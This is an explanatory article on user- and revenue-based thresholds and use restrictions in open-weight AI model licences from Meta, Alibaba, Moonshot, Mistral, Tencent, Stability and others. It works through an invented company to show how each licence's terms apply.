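# Usage-scale thresholds in open model licences as a tool of AI governance

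## What an open model licence is and how size came into it

An open model licence sets the legal terms under which a developer lets other people download an AI model and run it on their own machines. Some of these licences contain a scale clause, a term whose effect depends on how many users or how much revenue the licensee has. Meta brought the idea to wide notice in July 2023 with Llama 2, a language model that almost anyone could use for free, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission first. Other developers have since set their own thresholds, and 20 million dollars of revenue is a recurring figure. A rule that singles out the largest users somewhat resembles regulation, and people disagree about whether it achieves any of the same things.

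### Weights, and what a developer gives up with them

Users download a file of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The file for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's running notes on licences that fall short of open source. Producing the weights is the expensive part. Once they exist, anyone with enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour.

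A developer that keeps its weights and sells access over the internet can see requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, or swap in a safer version overnight. Publishing the weights ends that control over every copy that other people run. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". People can pass the file on indefinitely and train away its safeguards cheaply. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning the model for something else.

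The French company Mistral, for example, reports that its recent Large 4 model refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, a figure that applies to the model as released. Mistral has also warned that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Mistral Large 4* that anyone who runs their own copy will get those improvements only by moving to a newer version.

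Meta intended its first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, for a select group of researchers, but the model soon leaked online. Meta had no technical means of getting the file back, so it turned to legal demands. According to OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’* (2023), it sent take-down requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

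Before releasing an open model, a developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests or decide not to publish it. After release, the licence is one of the few means of control left, and its effect is doubtful. Özcan and colleagues judge that the enforceability of such terms is often limited, citing the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbade. If a licence restrains anyone, it restrains those who mind breaching it, a group that includes most large companies but excludes most criminals. This is a reason to take a clause aimed at large companies seriously.

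### The range of licences and the three kinds of limit

Permissive licences, which AI developers took over from ordinary software, are the most generous. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is longer and also grants patent rights, but its effect is similar for most users. Research-only terms are the most restrictive and rule out commercial use. A large group of custom licences, which some developers call "community" licences, falls between the two. Developers write these themselves, usually allow most commercial use for free, and then list exceptions.

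"Open-weight" is the safer term for all of these models, because it means only that people can download the parameters. In software, "open source" means that anyone may use, modify and redistribute the code under a standard licence, and in science it suggests that others can also see the data and methods. Many AI developers publish weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Özcan and colleagues therefore think the label "open source" often overstates how transparent a model is. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, also objects to restrictions on who may use a model and for what.

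The exceptions in custom licences are of three kinds, and one document can contain all of them.

- A limit by **scale** depends on the size of the user. The 700 million figure in the Llama 2 licence is the model for these.
- A limit by **purpose or field** depends on what the user does. Developers use such limits to rule out weapons work or surveillance, and also to reserve a line of business for themselves, such as selling access to the model.
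- A limit by **territory** depends on where the user is. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-Large model does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and Meta withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from companies with their principal place of business in the EU.

A single sentence of a licence can fall into more than one category. For example, a term that applies only to companies that sell access to the model and earn at least a certain amount sets limits by both field and scale. Several of the newest clauses have this form.

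### Llama 2 and its reception

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. The announcement described the model as open source and free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). The licence set a size limit in its additional commercial terms. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users (people who use a product at least once a month) in the month before the release had to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse.

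Reporters found the clause the same day. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) listed a few of Meta's social media competitors as the affected companies: Snapchat, which had reached 750 million monthly users that year, TikTok, which forecasters expected to reach 834 million, and the Chinese app WeChat, which had reached 700 million in 2016. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) added Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and quoted the analyst Ben Thompson on Telegram, which had just passed 800 million. Its headline described the licence as "Open for Everyone Other Than Really Large Rivals".

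The industry analysts whom Robison interviewed read it the same way. Rajesh Kandaswamy of Gartner thought that Meta wanted wide use of the model without helping its large competitors. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester thought Meta was trying to become the default provider and make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price, and that the clause encouraged cooperation from partners "too big to sue or buy". A Meta spokesperson declined to comment, so the motive has to be inferred. The list of companies above the threshold makes that fairly easy, as does another term of the licence, which barred users from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, according to the copy at ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts.

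According to Daring Fireball, Microsoft and Amazon were both above the threshold, yet both offered Llama 2 to their cloud customers from the first day. The clause cannot have been a flat ban for them, and it looks more like a way of making the largest companies negotiate. The threshold counted users of all a company's products, including those without any AI. Snap therefore needed permission even for a small experiment, while an AI start-up with 50 million people using Llama 2 every month did not. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users, and that it would be exciting to see machine-learning products reach a size where the licence mattered much. In 2023, then, the clause applied to companies because of the audiences they already had.

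Lambert still welcomed the release overall. He said Llama 2 was not fully open source, but was a far more open release of a leading language model than the field had seen for some years. Many developers evidently felt that a limit on a few very large companies did them no harm. Meta kept the 700 million figure in later generations, including in the Llama 3.2 terms it publishes for developers and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

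### The database precedent

Software companies had already tried to exclude a particular class of competitor through the terms of an otherwise open licence. The companies behind several popular databases gave their code away and earned money from hosting and support. Cloud firms, above all Amazon, then began to sell the same databases as a service without having to pay the companies that wrote them. In 2018 one of those companies, MongoDB, responded with the Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the source code of everything they use to run that service. Few cloud firms would accept this, so in practice they had to negotiate separate terms or not use the software. Elastic adopted the licence as an option in 2021, and Redis did the same in 2024.

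Amazon took the last open version of Elastic's search engine and developed it separately, and a group of large companies did the same with Redis. Willison records that both vendors later offered an open-source licence again, Elastic in 2024 and Redis in May 2025. They chose the AGPL, which allows resale as a service but requires a host that modifies the program to share its changes.

The database licences had no size threshold, so they bound a one-person hosting business as much as Amazon. Llama 2's restriction depended on size alone, whatever the company's activity. A competitor excluded by a database licence can continue developing an old version of the software. An old version of a model also remains usable, but making it competitive again may take a great deal of new training, so a model developer probably has more power over excluded competitors than a database developer does.

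### From rival platforms to hosts

Alibaba followed Meta within weeks. The licence for its first Qwen models, in August 2023, required commercial users to ask for permission if they had more than 100 million monthly users, and Tencent used the same number for Hunyuan-Large in 2024. But by July 2025 Alibaba was releasing its new Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, was using the MIT licence. Willison had already suggested that Meta's licence was becoming a liability, since developers now had good alternatives without such terms.

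Moonshot went the opposite way that same month. It released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with a mild added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars of monthly revenue display the model's name. Mistral used the same revenue threshold in December 2025 for Devstral 2, a coding model, but gave companies above it no rights under the licence at all. In July 2026, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 set a threshold for hosts, the companies that run an open-weight model on their own servers and sell access to it. A host needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months. That is a twelfth of Kimi K2's revenue threshold, which comes to 240 million dollars a year.

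Mistral then dropped the threshold. Its licence for Large 4, dated 29 October 2026, requires any company in the business of selling access to models to get Mistral's agreement before using Large 4 commercially, however little the company earns. Cornelißen notes that ordinary products built on the model face almost no other conditions. The licence thus limits use by field, with no scale clause, which brings model licensing close to where the database companies were in 2018. The focus on hosts is also practical, because Large 4 in its standard form needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, so most teams that want the model will rent it and the revenue will go to the hosts.

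### What Meta releases now

Meta's practice has changed twice in 2026. In April it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights, which Fortune (2026) noted as a break with the Llama years. In August it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, and published a long essay in which Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, 2026). Meta released Glimmer under plain Apache 2.0, with no size limit, according to the announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*. Meta still offered developers the older Llama 3 and Llama 4 models in August.

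Muse Spark Open, the larger release, followed on 15 October, with 816 billion parameters against Glimmer's 30 billion and a new licence, the Muse Model License. Riley (2026) sets out the main terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing. A company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months, a rule very close to Moonshot's. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and military and critical-infrastructure uses are prohibited. These terms do not include the Llama licences' threshold of 700 million users. Mistral had already split its Devstral models in the same way, releasing the small one under Apache 2.0 and the large one with the revenue limit, so companies tend to apply the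 limit to the model that is worth charging for.

Meta keeps Muse Wonder, its most capable model, closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). The safety section of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and an evaluation against the company's own release thresholds. A separate one-sentence section on the licence mentions "limited commercial terms". Meta thus presents the training, the testing, the decision about what to publish and the ban on certain uses as safety measures, but not the revenue threshold.

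A threshold could still do more than its drafter intended. The companies above it are few and easy to find, they have assets and lawyers, and a fault in a model they deploy can reach a very large number of people. But if crossing the threshold only requires a company to sign a contract and pay, the clause is just a way to charge large users. To count as governance, it would have to change how they run the model in a way that is relevant to the harm the model might do, and someone would have to be able to notice and act when they ignored the requirement.

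## How to read a scale clause

A scale clause is usually only a sentence or two long, but people tend to remember just the number, which is a poor guide on its own. Two of the licences below have a threshold of 100 million monthly users, yet a company that grows past that figure a year after the release needs permission under only one of them.

The Llama 4 clause is a good place to start. Under Meta's terms of 5 April 2025, a company must request a licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion", and until it agrees the company has no rights to the model at all. To read a clause like this, one has to answer six questions:

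1. Does the threshold measure users or revenue?
2. Whose users or revenue count: those of one product, of the whole company, or of its affiliates (companies under the same control) as well?
3. When does the test apply: once, usually at release (a snapshot test), or whenever the company crosses the line (a continuing test)?
4. What happens to a company above the threshold?
5. Who decides whether it may carry on?
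6. Does the clause extend to derivatives, meaning models that someone has made from the original?

Seven licences show how scale clauses vary. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024) for Qwen2.5-72B and Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 licence (2025) both set the threshold at 100 million users. Moonshot AI wrote a *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2, reused its added clause for K2.5 with only the model's name changed, then wrote new terms for *Kimi-K3*. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) covers Devstral 2. Stability AI's community licence (2024) has the lowest revenue threshold.

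| Licence | Threshold | Whose figures count | When | Above the threshold | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 700 million monthly users | All products of the company and its affiliates | Once, for the month before release | No rights unless Meta agrees | Not named, but the right to make them goes too |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 million monthly users | "Your product or service" | At any time | Commercial users need Alibaba's permission | Not named, but the right to make them goes too |
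| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 100 million monthly users | All the company's products | Once, for the month before release | No rights unless Tencent agrees | Yes, including models trained on outputs |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month | A single product | At any time | The product must show the model's name | Yes, undefined |
| Kimi K3 | $20 million in any 12 months | The company and its affiliates, if one of them is a host | At any time | No commercial use without an agreement with Moonshot | Yes, undefined |
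| Devstral 2 | $20 million a month | The company's consolidated accounts | Every month | No rights unless Mistral agrees | Yes, including those from third parties |
| Stability AI | $1 million a year | The company and its affiliates | At any time | The licence ends, and Stability may grant another | Yes, including models trained on outputs |

Kimi K3's licence also keeps the K2 label rule, with the same thresholds. It therefore contains two figures of 20 million dollars, one for the whole group's annual revenue and one for a single product's monthly revenue.

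### Whose users and whose revenue

A free game can have 100 million players and earn very little, while a company that sells software to banks can earn 20 million dollars a month from a few hundred customers. Whether a clause counts users or revenue therefore determines which kind of company it affects. Neither figure measures how much anyone uses the model. An older Stability AI licence came closer by also counting requests to the model. Commercial users needed permission once they had more than 100,000 monthly users, or once they and their affiliates made more than a million requests in a calendar month. Requests measure use directly, and a company can count them from its server logs.

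The wording around the number determines whose figures count towards it. Suppose a company has a messaging app with 800 million users and puts Kimi K2 into a separate drawing tool with two million. The drawing tool needs no label as long as its own revenue is modest, because Moonshot's K2 terms apply to each product separately. To use Llama 4 in the same tool, the company would need Meta's permission if the messaging app was already that large when Llama 4 came out. Tencent's Hunyuan licence counts all the licensee's products but does not mention affiliates, so a large group could arguably use the model through a subsidiary with few users of its own.

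Summaries often lose this difference. *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (Laurent, 2026), a guide for businesses, first describes the K2 label as a duty that begins once "a licensee" exceeds the figures, and only later refers to the licensee's product. Under the first description, a company with several products might have to label all of them.

Of these developers, only Stability defines "affiliate". Two companies are affiliates if one controls more than 50% of the other's votes, or if a common owner controls more than 50% of the votes in both. Meta and Moonshot use the word without defining it, so it is unclear whether joint ventures and large minority stakes count. Mistral instead uses "global consolidated monthly revenue". Consolidated accounts combine a company with the subsidiaries below it, so a small subsidiary of a very large group might argue that its parent's revenue does not count,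 though Mistral probably did not intend this. Mistral's licence also refers to the revenue of "your employer", which, read literally, bars an engineer at a large bank from running Devstral 2 at home for a hobby project.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 clause counts all the revenue of the licensee and its affiliates towards the 20 million dollar threshold, whatever the source. It is probably the easiest clause to misread, because it is natural to assume that only revenue from K3 counts. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of Chinese licences on the business site Huxiu, gives two examples. A start-up that earns 19 million dollars a year, all from selling access to models, stays below the threshold. A cloud company with 10 billion dollars of annual revenue may need an agreement as soon as it starts to offer K3, before it has earned anything from K3.

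The clause applies only if the licensee or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business. Moonshot defines this as giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The business does not have to use K3, so a cloud company that hosts only other developers' models and wants K3 just for a shopping assistant would still need an agreement before using K3 commercially.

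Alibaba adopted a similar clause in August 2026 for Qwen3.8-Max, its largest open-weight model. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), the revenue threshold is $50 million in any twelve months, and it applies both to hosts and to businesses that offer an "AI work assistant". 虎嗅网 explains that these assistants are mainly coding and office products. The licence gives Alibaba's own coding tool, Qoder, as an example and excludes translation and shopping tools. The threshold is measured against a company's total revenue, including that of its affiliates. But DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the rule applies to services built on the model "with revenue over $50 million annually", which most readers would take to mean the service's revenue.

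虎嗅网 reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires a company to get separate authorisation for its M3 model once the product or service that uses the model earns more than 20 million dollars a year. A large company can therefore try M3 in a small product without negotiating first. K3's terms would not allow this if the company were also a host.

### Snapshot and continuing tests

Meta tests a company's size once for each version of Llama. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives a release date of 25 September 2024, so the test uses the company's user count for August 2024. For Llama 4, it uses the count for March 2025. A company that first passed the threshold of 700 million users in December 2024 and stayed above it needs permission to use Llama 4 but not Llama 3.2. A company that first passes the threshold in 2026 doesn't need permission for either version.

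The shorthand "free below 700 million users" is wrong in both directions. A company that was above the threshold in March 2025 and has since lost half its users still has to ask Meta for a licence. A company founded in May 2025 had no users on the relevant date and can grow to any size without asking. The text does not settle what happens when a very large company buys a small licensee after the release. The buyer is now an affiliate, but Meta did not specify the date on which to decide who counts as one.

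A snapshot is useful to a start-up that builds its product on Llama, because the company and its investors know that it will not lose the licence by becoming successful. But a snapshot works badly as a safety measure, because the number of people a faulty model can affect depends on how many use it today. Meta's test in effect produces a fixed list of companies that were already very large in one month, and the list becomes less accurate every year.

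Tencent also uses a snapshot. Its date for Hunyuan Image 3.0 is 28 September 2025, so companies have to check their user figures for August. The threshold varies by model. Tencent set it at only one million users for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which generates 3D objects.

The Qwen2.5 clause contains no date. It applies if "your product or service has more than 100 million monthly active users", and the present tense most naturally means that the test continues for as long as the company uses the model. But Alibaba Cloud drafted the clause loosely. The next sentence forbids licensees to exercise their rights without express authorisation and does not repeat the size condition. Read alone, it would cancel the licence for everyone, so one has to read the two sentences together.

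Continuing tests also differ in the period they cover. Mistral AI's test uses revenue from the preceding month. A toy retailer that earns 30 million dollars in December and 10 million in every other month would lose its rights to Devstral 2 in January and regain them in February. Moonshot's test for K3 covers "any consecutive 12 months", so a company that exceeds the threshold once may remain over it permanently. A host that earned 25 million dollars in one year and then shrank to 5 million would still have had a 12-month period above the threshold. Moonshot may have meant the most recent 12 months, although it did not specify this.

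None of the continuing tests includes a grace period. Under the Stability AI licence, a company's rights end on the date its annual revenue passes a million dollars. A growing company therefore has to watch its figures and start negotiating, or prepare to switch models, before it reaches the threshold.

### What happens above the threshold, and who decides

Kimi K2's licence has the mildest consequence for crossing the threshold. A product above it must "prominently display" the model's name on its user interface, and the company keeps all its other rights without asking for permission. The clause is closer to an advertising requirement than to a ban on large commercial users.

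Devstral 2's licence has the same title and the same threshold of 20 million dollars a month, but its effect is far harsher. A company above the threshold has no rights under the licence, and VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model including open source* points out that this rules out even internal use. Neither the title, "Modified MIT License", nor the announcement, Mistral AI's *Introducing* (2025), indicates this. The announcement describes both Devstral 2 and its smaller sibling as "open-source and permissively licensed", which is accurate for the smaller model, under Apache 2.0. A company above the threshold that relied on that description to use Devstral 2 would be using it without a licence.

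The Kimi K3 licence falls between the two. Moonshot exempts internal use, defined strictly as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A large host whose staff use K3 to summarise their meetings needs no agreement. If the same staff use K3 to write replies to customers, the outputs reach third parties and the exemption no longer applies. Moonshot also exempts anyone who gets K3 through its own products or its "certified inference partners", so a company above the threshold can avoid negotiating an agreement by using K3 through a partner that has already negotiated one.

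The definition of a host also excludes companies that only relay requests to a model running elsewhere. These resellers earn the difference between the price they pay for access and the price they charge, as *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from the financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains. Many of the companies that offer K3 are hosts, including DigitalOcean and Together AI. Customers may find it hard to tell hosts from resellers because both sell access in much the same way.

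None of the seven clauses contains a price. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, but 华尔街见闻 stresses that passing 20 million dollars only triggers a negotiation, in which 30% is one of the terms Moonshot has proposed.

Under all seven licences, a company initially decides for itself whether it is above the threshold. None of the licences requires it to report its users or revenue, although Stability does require commercial users to register. The developer then decides whether to grant a licence. Meta, Tencent, Mistral and Stability reserve this decision to their "sole discretion" and set no criteria or deadline. Showing that it runs the model safely does not give a company a stronger claim to a licence, and the developer may refuse for purely commercial reasons.

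Z.ai departed from this pattern with GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a clause that defines hosts almost exactly as Moonshot does but sets the threshold at 10 billion dollars of group revenue in any twelve months, 500 times Moonshot's figure. A host above the threshold must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use, which is much closer to governance than a duty to sign a contract. But Z.ai alone determines the review's scope and method, so the clause would permit a thorough test of the host's defences, a short questionnaire, or a review designed so that a competitor would never pass.

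A developer's next model may not have the same terms. In April 2026, MiniMax barred all commercial use of M2.7 without its written permission, then introduced the 20-million-dollar threshold with M3 two months later. Alibaba instead tightened its terms in August. It removed the 50-million-dollar threshold for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model released within weeks of Qwen3.8-Max, so hosts and work-assistant businesses of any size need permission, according to 虎嗅网.

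### Derivatives and finished products

A company above a threshold might try to avoid the clause by taking a fine-tuned version of the model from someone smaller. Mistral AI ruled this out expressly: its restriction applies to derivatives, modifications and combined works "whether provided by Mistral AI or by a third party". (The sentence begins by referring to a restriction "in (b)", although the licence has no paragraph (b). This is presumably left over from an earlier draft, and the meaning is clear enough without it.)

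Meta gets a similar result by requiring anyone who passes on Llama 4, or a model made from it, to include a copy of the agreement. The recipient then has to check how large it was on the release date. The one exception is for a company that receives Llama "as part of an integrated end user product". For example, a company with a billion users can buy a helpdesk program that contains Llama without asking Meta, as long as the seller is properly licensed. Meta did not define an integrated product, so whether a thin wrapper around the model qualifies is open to argument.

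Tencent's licence has nearly the same sentence, but it waives Section 3, which contains the rules on distribution, while the scale clause is in Section 4. Taken literally, the licence therefore requires a company that was above the threshold in August 2025 to get Tencent's permission even for a finished product that it buys from someone else. Tencent may have intended this, or it may have adapted Meta's sentence and cited the wrong section.

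### One company under seven licences

Larkfield is an invented company that makes a note-taking app. When a new model comes out, the app has 90 million monthly users. Larkfield earns 1.5 million dollars a month, as it has for the past year. Twelve months later, the app has 130 million users and Larkfield earns 25 million dollars a month. Larkfield also sells an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send prompts to the model on Larkfield's servers. The API never brings in more than a million dollars a month. Larkfield has no affiliates. For comparison, suppose that it grows by the same amount each month and that all seven models came out on the same day.

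| Licence | On release day | A year later | When the position changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Free to use | Free to use | Never |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | Free to use | Free to use | Never |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Free to use | Needs permission | Month 4, above 100 million users |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Free to use | Free, with a label in the app | Month 4, above 100 million users |
| Kimi K3 | Free to use | Needs an agreement, and a label in the app | Month 2 for the agreement, month 4 for the label |
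| Devstral 2 | Free to use | No rights | Month 11, after a month above $20 million |
| Stability AI | Needs a paid or other separate licence | The same | Already above $1 million a year |

Qwen2.5 and Hunyuan have the same threshold but give opposite results, solely because Tencent counts users only in the month before release. If Larkfield had chosen Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which has a limit of one million users, it would have needed permission from the first day.

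The K3 result is the most likely to surprise Larkfield's managers. At 1.5 million dollars a month, the company's rolling twelve-month total starts at 18 million, just below the 20 million threshold, and passes it in the second month. The API has earned very little by then, but it lets outsiders write their own prompts, which probably makes Larkfield a host. As a host, Larkfield needs an agreement for every commercial use of K3, including the note-taking app. If it closed the API, it would still have to show the label but would not need the agreement. It could also keep the API and limit customers to one fixed task, such as summarising a document, though it would then have to judge how much control over the inputs is "meaningful". If Larkfield used MiniMax M3 only in the API, it would never reach the threshold, because the API earns at most 12 million dollars a year. It would only have to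 show a label and send MiniMax a single notice.

Now suppose that a large industrial group buys Larkfield in the first month. The group's revenue would count at once under the Kimi K3 and Stability licences. Nothing would change under the Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5 licences, whose thresholds apply only to the product. Under the Devstral 2 licence, the outcome would depend on whose consolidated accounts are used. Under the Llama 4 licence, if the group already had more than 700 million users when the model was released, the outcome would depend on the date used to decide who is an affiliate.

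### What the texts leave uncertain

Larkfield's results look exact only because its figures are assumed. None of the user thresholds in the first table comes with a definition of an active user, so Larkfield could count accounts, devices or people, and include or leave out visitors who never log in. If its 130 million "users" are accounts, and many people have two, the number of people might be 95 million, and Larkfield would not need Alibaba's permission. A company with several apps also has to decide whether someone who uses two of them counts once or twice. The older Stability AI licence specified that each user was "a natural person", which rules out automated accounts and probably duplicates, but doesn't say how much someone has to do to count as active.

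Users are harder to define when a host offers the model through an API. They might be the few hundred companies that pay for the API or the millions of people who use those companies' products. The host cannot easily count the second group because it sees only the requests.

Revenue depends heavily on how it is counted, although it seems a firmer measure because companies already keep accounts. When a customer pays 120 dollars for a year's subscription, Larkfield might record 120 dollars in January or 10 dollars each month, and the choice can affect whether it crosses a monthly threshold like Mistral's. If Larkfield's 18 million dollars a year is what remains after app stores keep 30% of each sale, its customers paid nearly 26 million. Counted that way, its revenue was above the K3 threshold before K3 came out. Stability's "annual revenue" could refer to a calendar year, a financial year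 or the last twelve months. Moonshot's "aggregate revenue" is also unclear for corporate groups, because consolidated accounts leave out sales between companies in the same group, but a plain sum would include them.

Companies that sign a separate agreement can settle these points in it, though this evidently takes time. 华尔街见闻 reports that in early talks over K3, Moonshot and the three large cloud firms had not fully agreed on how to count the revenue they would share, what usage data Moonshot would receive, or how to audit the cloud firms' sales.

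The Kimi K2 label depends on whether the model "is used for" a product, and that phrase drew criticism within days of the release. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post to the Open Source Initiative's licence-discussion list, Duan (2025) asked whether the clause would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained a different model on the data. ("Badgeware" is software whose licence requires a visible credit.) The same question arises for programmers who use K2 to write an app that contains no AI. Moonshot kept the phrase in the K3 licence and added the exemption for internal use, which helps in the dataset case if the company keeps both the data and the new model to itself. It helps less with the app, because the code K3 wrote is an output that the company ships to customers.

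Duan also asked what counts as a derivative work. A fine-tuned copy is easy to classify, since it contains most of the original weights. Distillation is harder, because the developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new model behaves similarly but contains none of the original weights. Stability AI and Tencent include distilled models in their definitions. Moonshot gives no definition for K2 or K3, and Mistral gives none for Devstral 2. If Larkfield used K2 to train a small model and then removed K2 from the app, it could not tell from the licence whether it had to keep the label.

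Duan's last question concerned sublicensing, where a licence holder grants rights to others. The MIT text allows this, and Moonshot left the permission in place, which makes it unclear whose users to count. A three-person company might adapt K2 and license the result to a phone maker with 150 million customers. The clause refers to "your commercial products or services", and the small company has almost no users. The phone maker obtains a copy of the weights, so it is probably a licensee itself and has to show the label. But if it signed a contract only with the small company, and that company did not pass on Moonshot's terms, the phone maker might not know about the label rule.

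## Restrictions by purpose and field

A rule like Moonshot's labelling requirement can get lost when a model is passed on. Licences that restrict what people do with a model usually deal with this by requiring anyone who shares it to include the same restrictions in their own contracts. Unlike scale clauses, use restrictions apply to a student as much as to a cloud company.

### The list, the duty to pass it on, and termination

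BigScience, an international research collaboration, set the pattern in 2022 with the licence for its language model BLOOM. The preamble, in the copy at ScanCode LicenseDB, says that the community "does not aim to impose its values" on users but wants to prevent inappropriate uses of its work. BigScience then adapted the licence so that other developers could apply it to their own models. It called the new version OpenRAIL-M and describes the two texts as almost the same. RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence" and M for "model". According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, "open" refers to free access and flexible reuse, and "responsible" to the restrictions.

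An attachment to the licence lists the forbidden uses, including defaming or harassing other people. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include those restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs its use. BigScience puts the same condition on hosts, so a company that only sells access to the model must also include the restrictions in its customer terms.

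Suppose Larkfield, the invented note-taking company, fine-tunes a model released under OpenRAIL-M and licenses the result to a phone maker, which lets app developers send prompts to the model. Larkfield must include the licence's list of use restrictions in its contract with the phone maker, which must include the list in its terms for developers. If a developer then uses the model to harass people, the phone maker can close the account under its own contract, without involving BigScience. But if Larkfield leaves the list out of its contract, it is in breach of the licence, and the phone maker may never learn that the restrictions exist.

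BigCode, a related project that released the code-writing model StarCoder, loosened this duty by letting people who share the model replace its restrictions with similar ones that "accomplish the same purpose". This is convenient for a company with its own standard terms, but the restrictions may change a little each time someone rewrites them.

Meta's Llama 3.1 licence has the plainest terms on breach. Meta may terminate the agreement if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Other developers reserve a right to restrict the person's use, according to the policy comparison in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Both remedies depend on the developer finding out about the breach and the user complying with an instruction about a file on their own computer.

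### How the main families differ

Developers differ mostly in where they put the list and how firmly they attach it to the licence.

| Terms | Where the list is | How later users receive it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | Attached to the licence | As an enforceable term in every later agreement | Restriction of use |
| Llama 3.1 and later | In a separate policy that the licence makes binding | With a copy of the licence | Termination, with a duty to delete |
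| Gemma before version 4 | In a separate policy that the terms make binding | Later terms must not conflict with Google's | Restriction of use |
| Qwen models under Apache 2.0 | On a website, with no mention in the licence | No duty to pass it on | Warnings or removal |
| Gemma 4, downloaded | No list in the licence | Nothing to pass on | Nothing |

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* (AUP) bans malware and any use connected with the "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the Llama 4 version repeats those words. Meta also bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, but it may use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid. Official certification as an infrastructure operator makes no difference in either case. Because the restriction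 depends on the task, a company has to check each new use of Llama, whereas it can check once against Meta's user threshold.

Google used a similar structure for its Gemma models. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* made a separate prohibited-use policy part of the agreement, and the policy covered people who let others misuse the model as well as those who misused it themselves. In the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google reserved the right to update the policy "from time to time". This made its list of prohibited uses less stable than Meta's, which has a separate version for each generation of Llama. A business could download Gemma for a permitted purpose and find that purpose prohibited a year later.

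Google dropped these terms for Gemma 4, which it released on 2 April 2026 as the first Gemma under Apache 2.0. Google said in its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), that developers would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". But its prohibited-use policy still applies to people who use the same model on Google's servers. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked which hobby projects would break the rules. The reply was that Google's service terms and prohibited-use policy applied because Dawid_M used Gemma through Google's API rather than downloading the weights. Google has thus kept the policy only where it can see requests and close accounts.

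Meta's two Muse releases follow a similar pattern. The small one, Glimmer, is about the size of the largest Gemma 4 model and has no use restrictions, while the much larger Muse Spark Open has them. A developer may reasonably care more about misuse of a stronger model, but commercial convenience explains the pattern equally well, since small models compete with many others that have no conditions.

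### Terms that protect the safeguards

A developer can also forbid people to remove the model's safety features, whatever their purpose. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bars any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, which does not breach this rule. A safety researcher who removes the refusals to study how the model behaves without them probably does breach it, though Meta invites researchers whose work the policy forbids to ask for permission.

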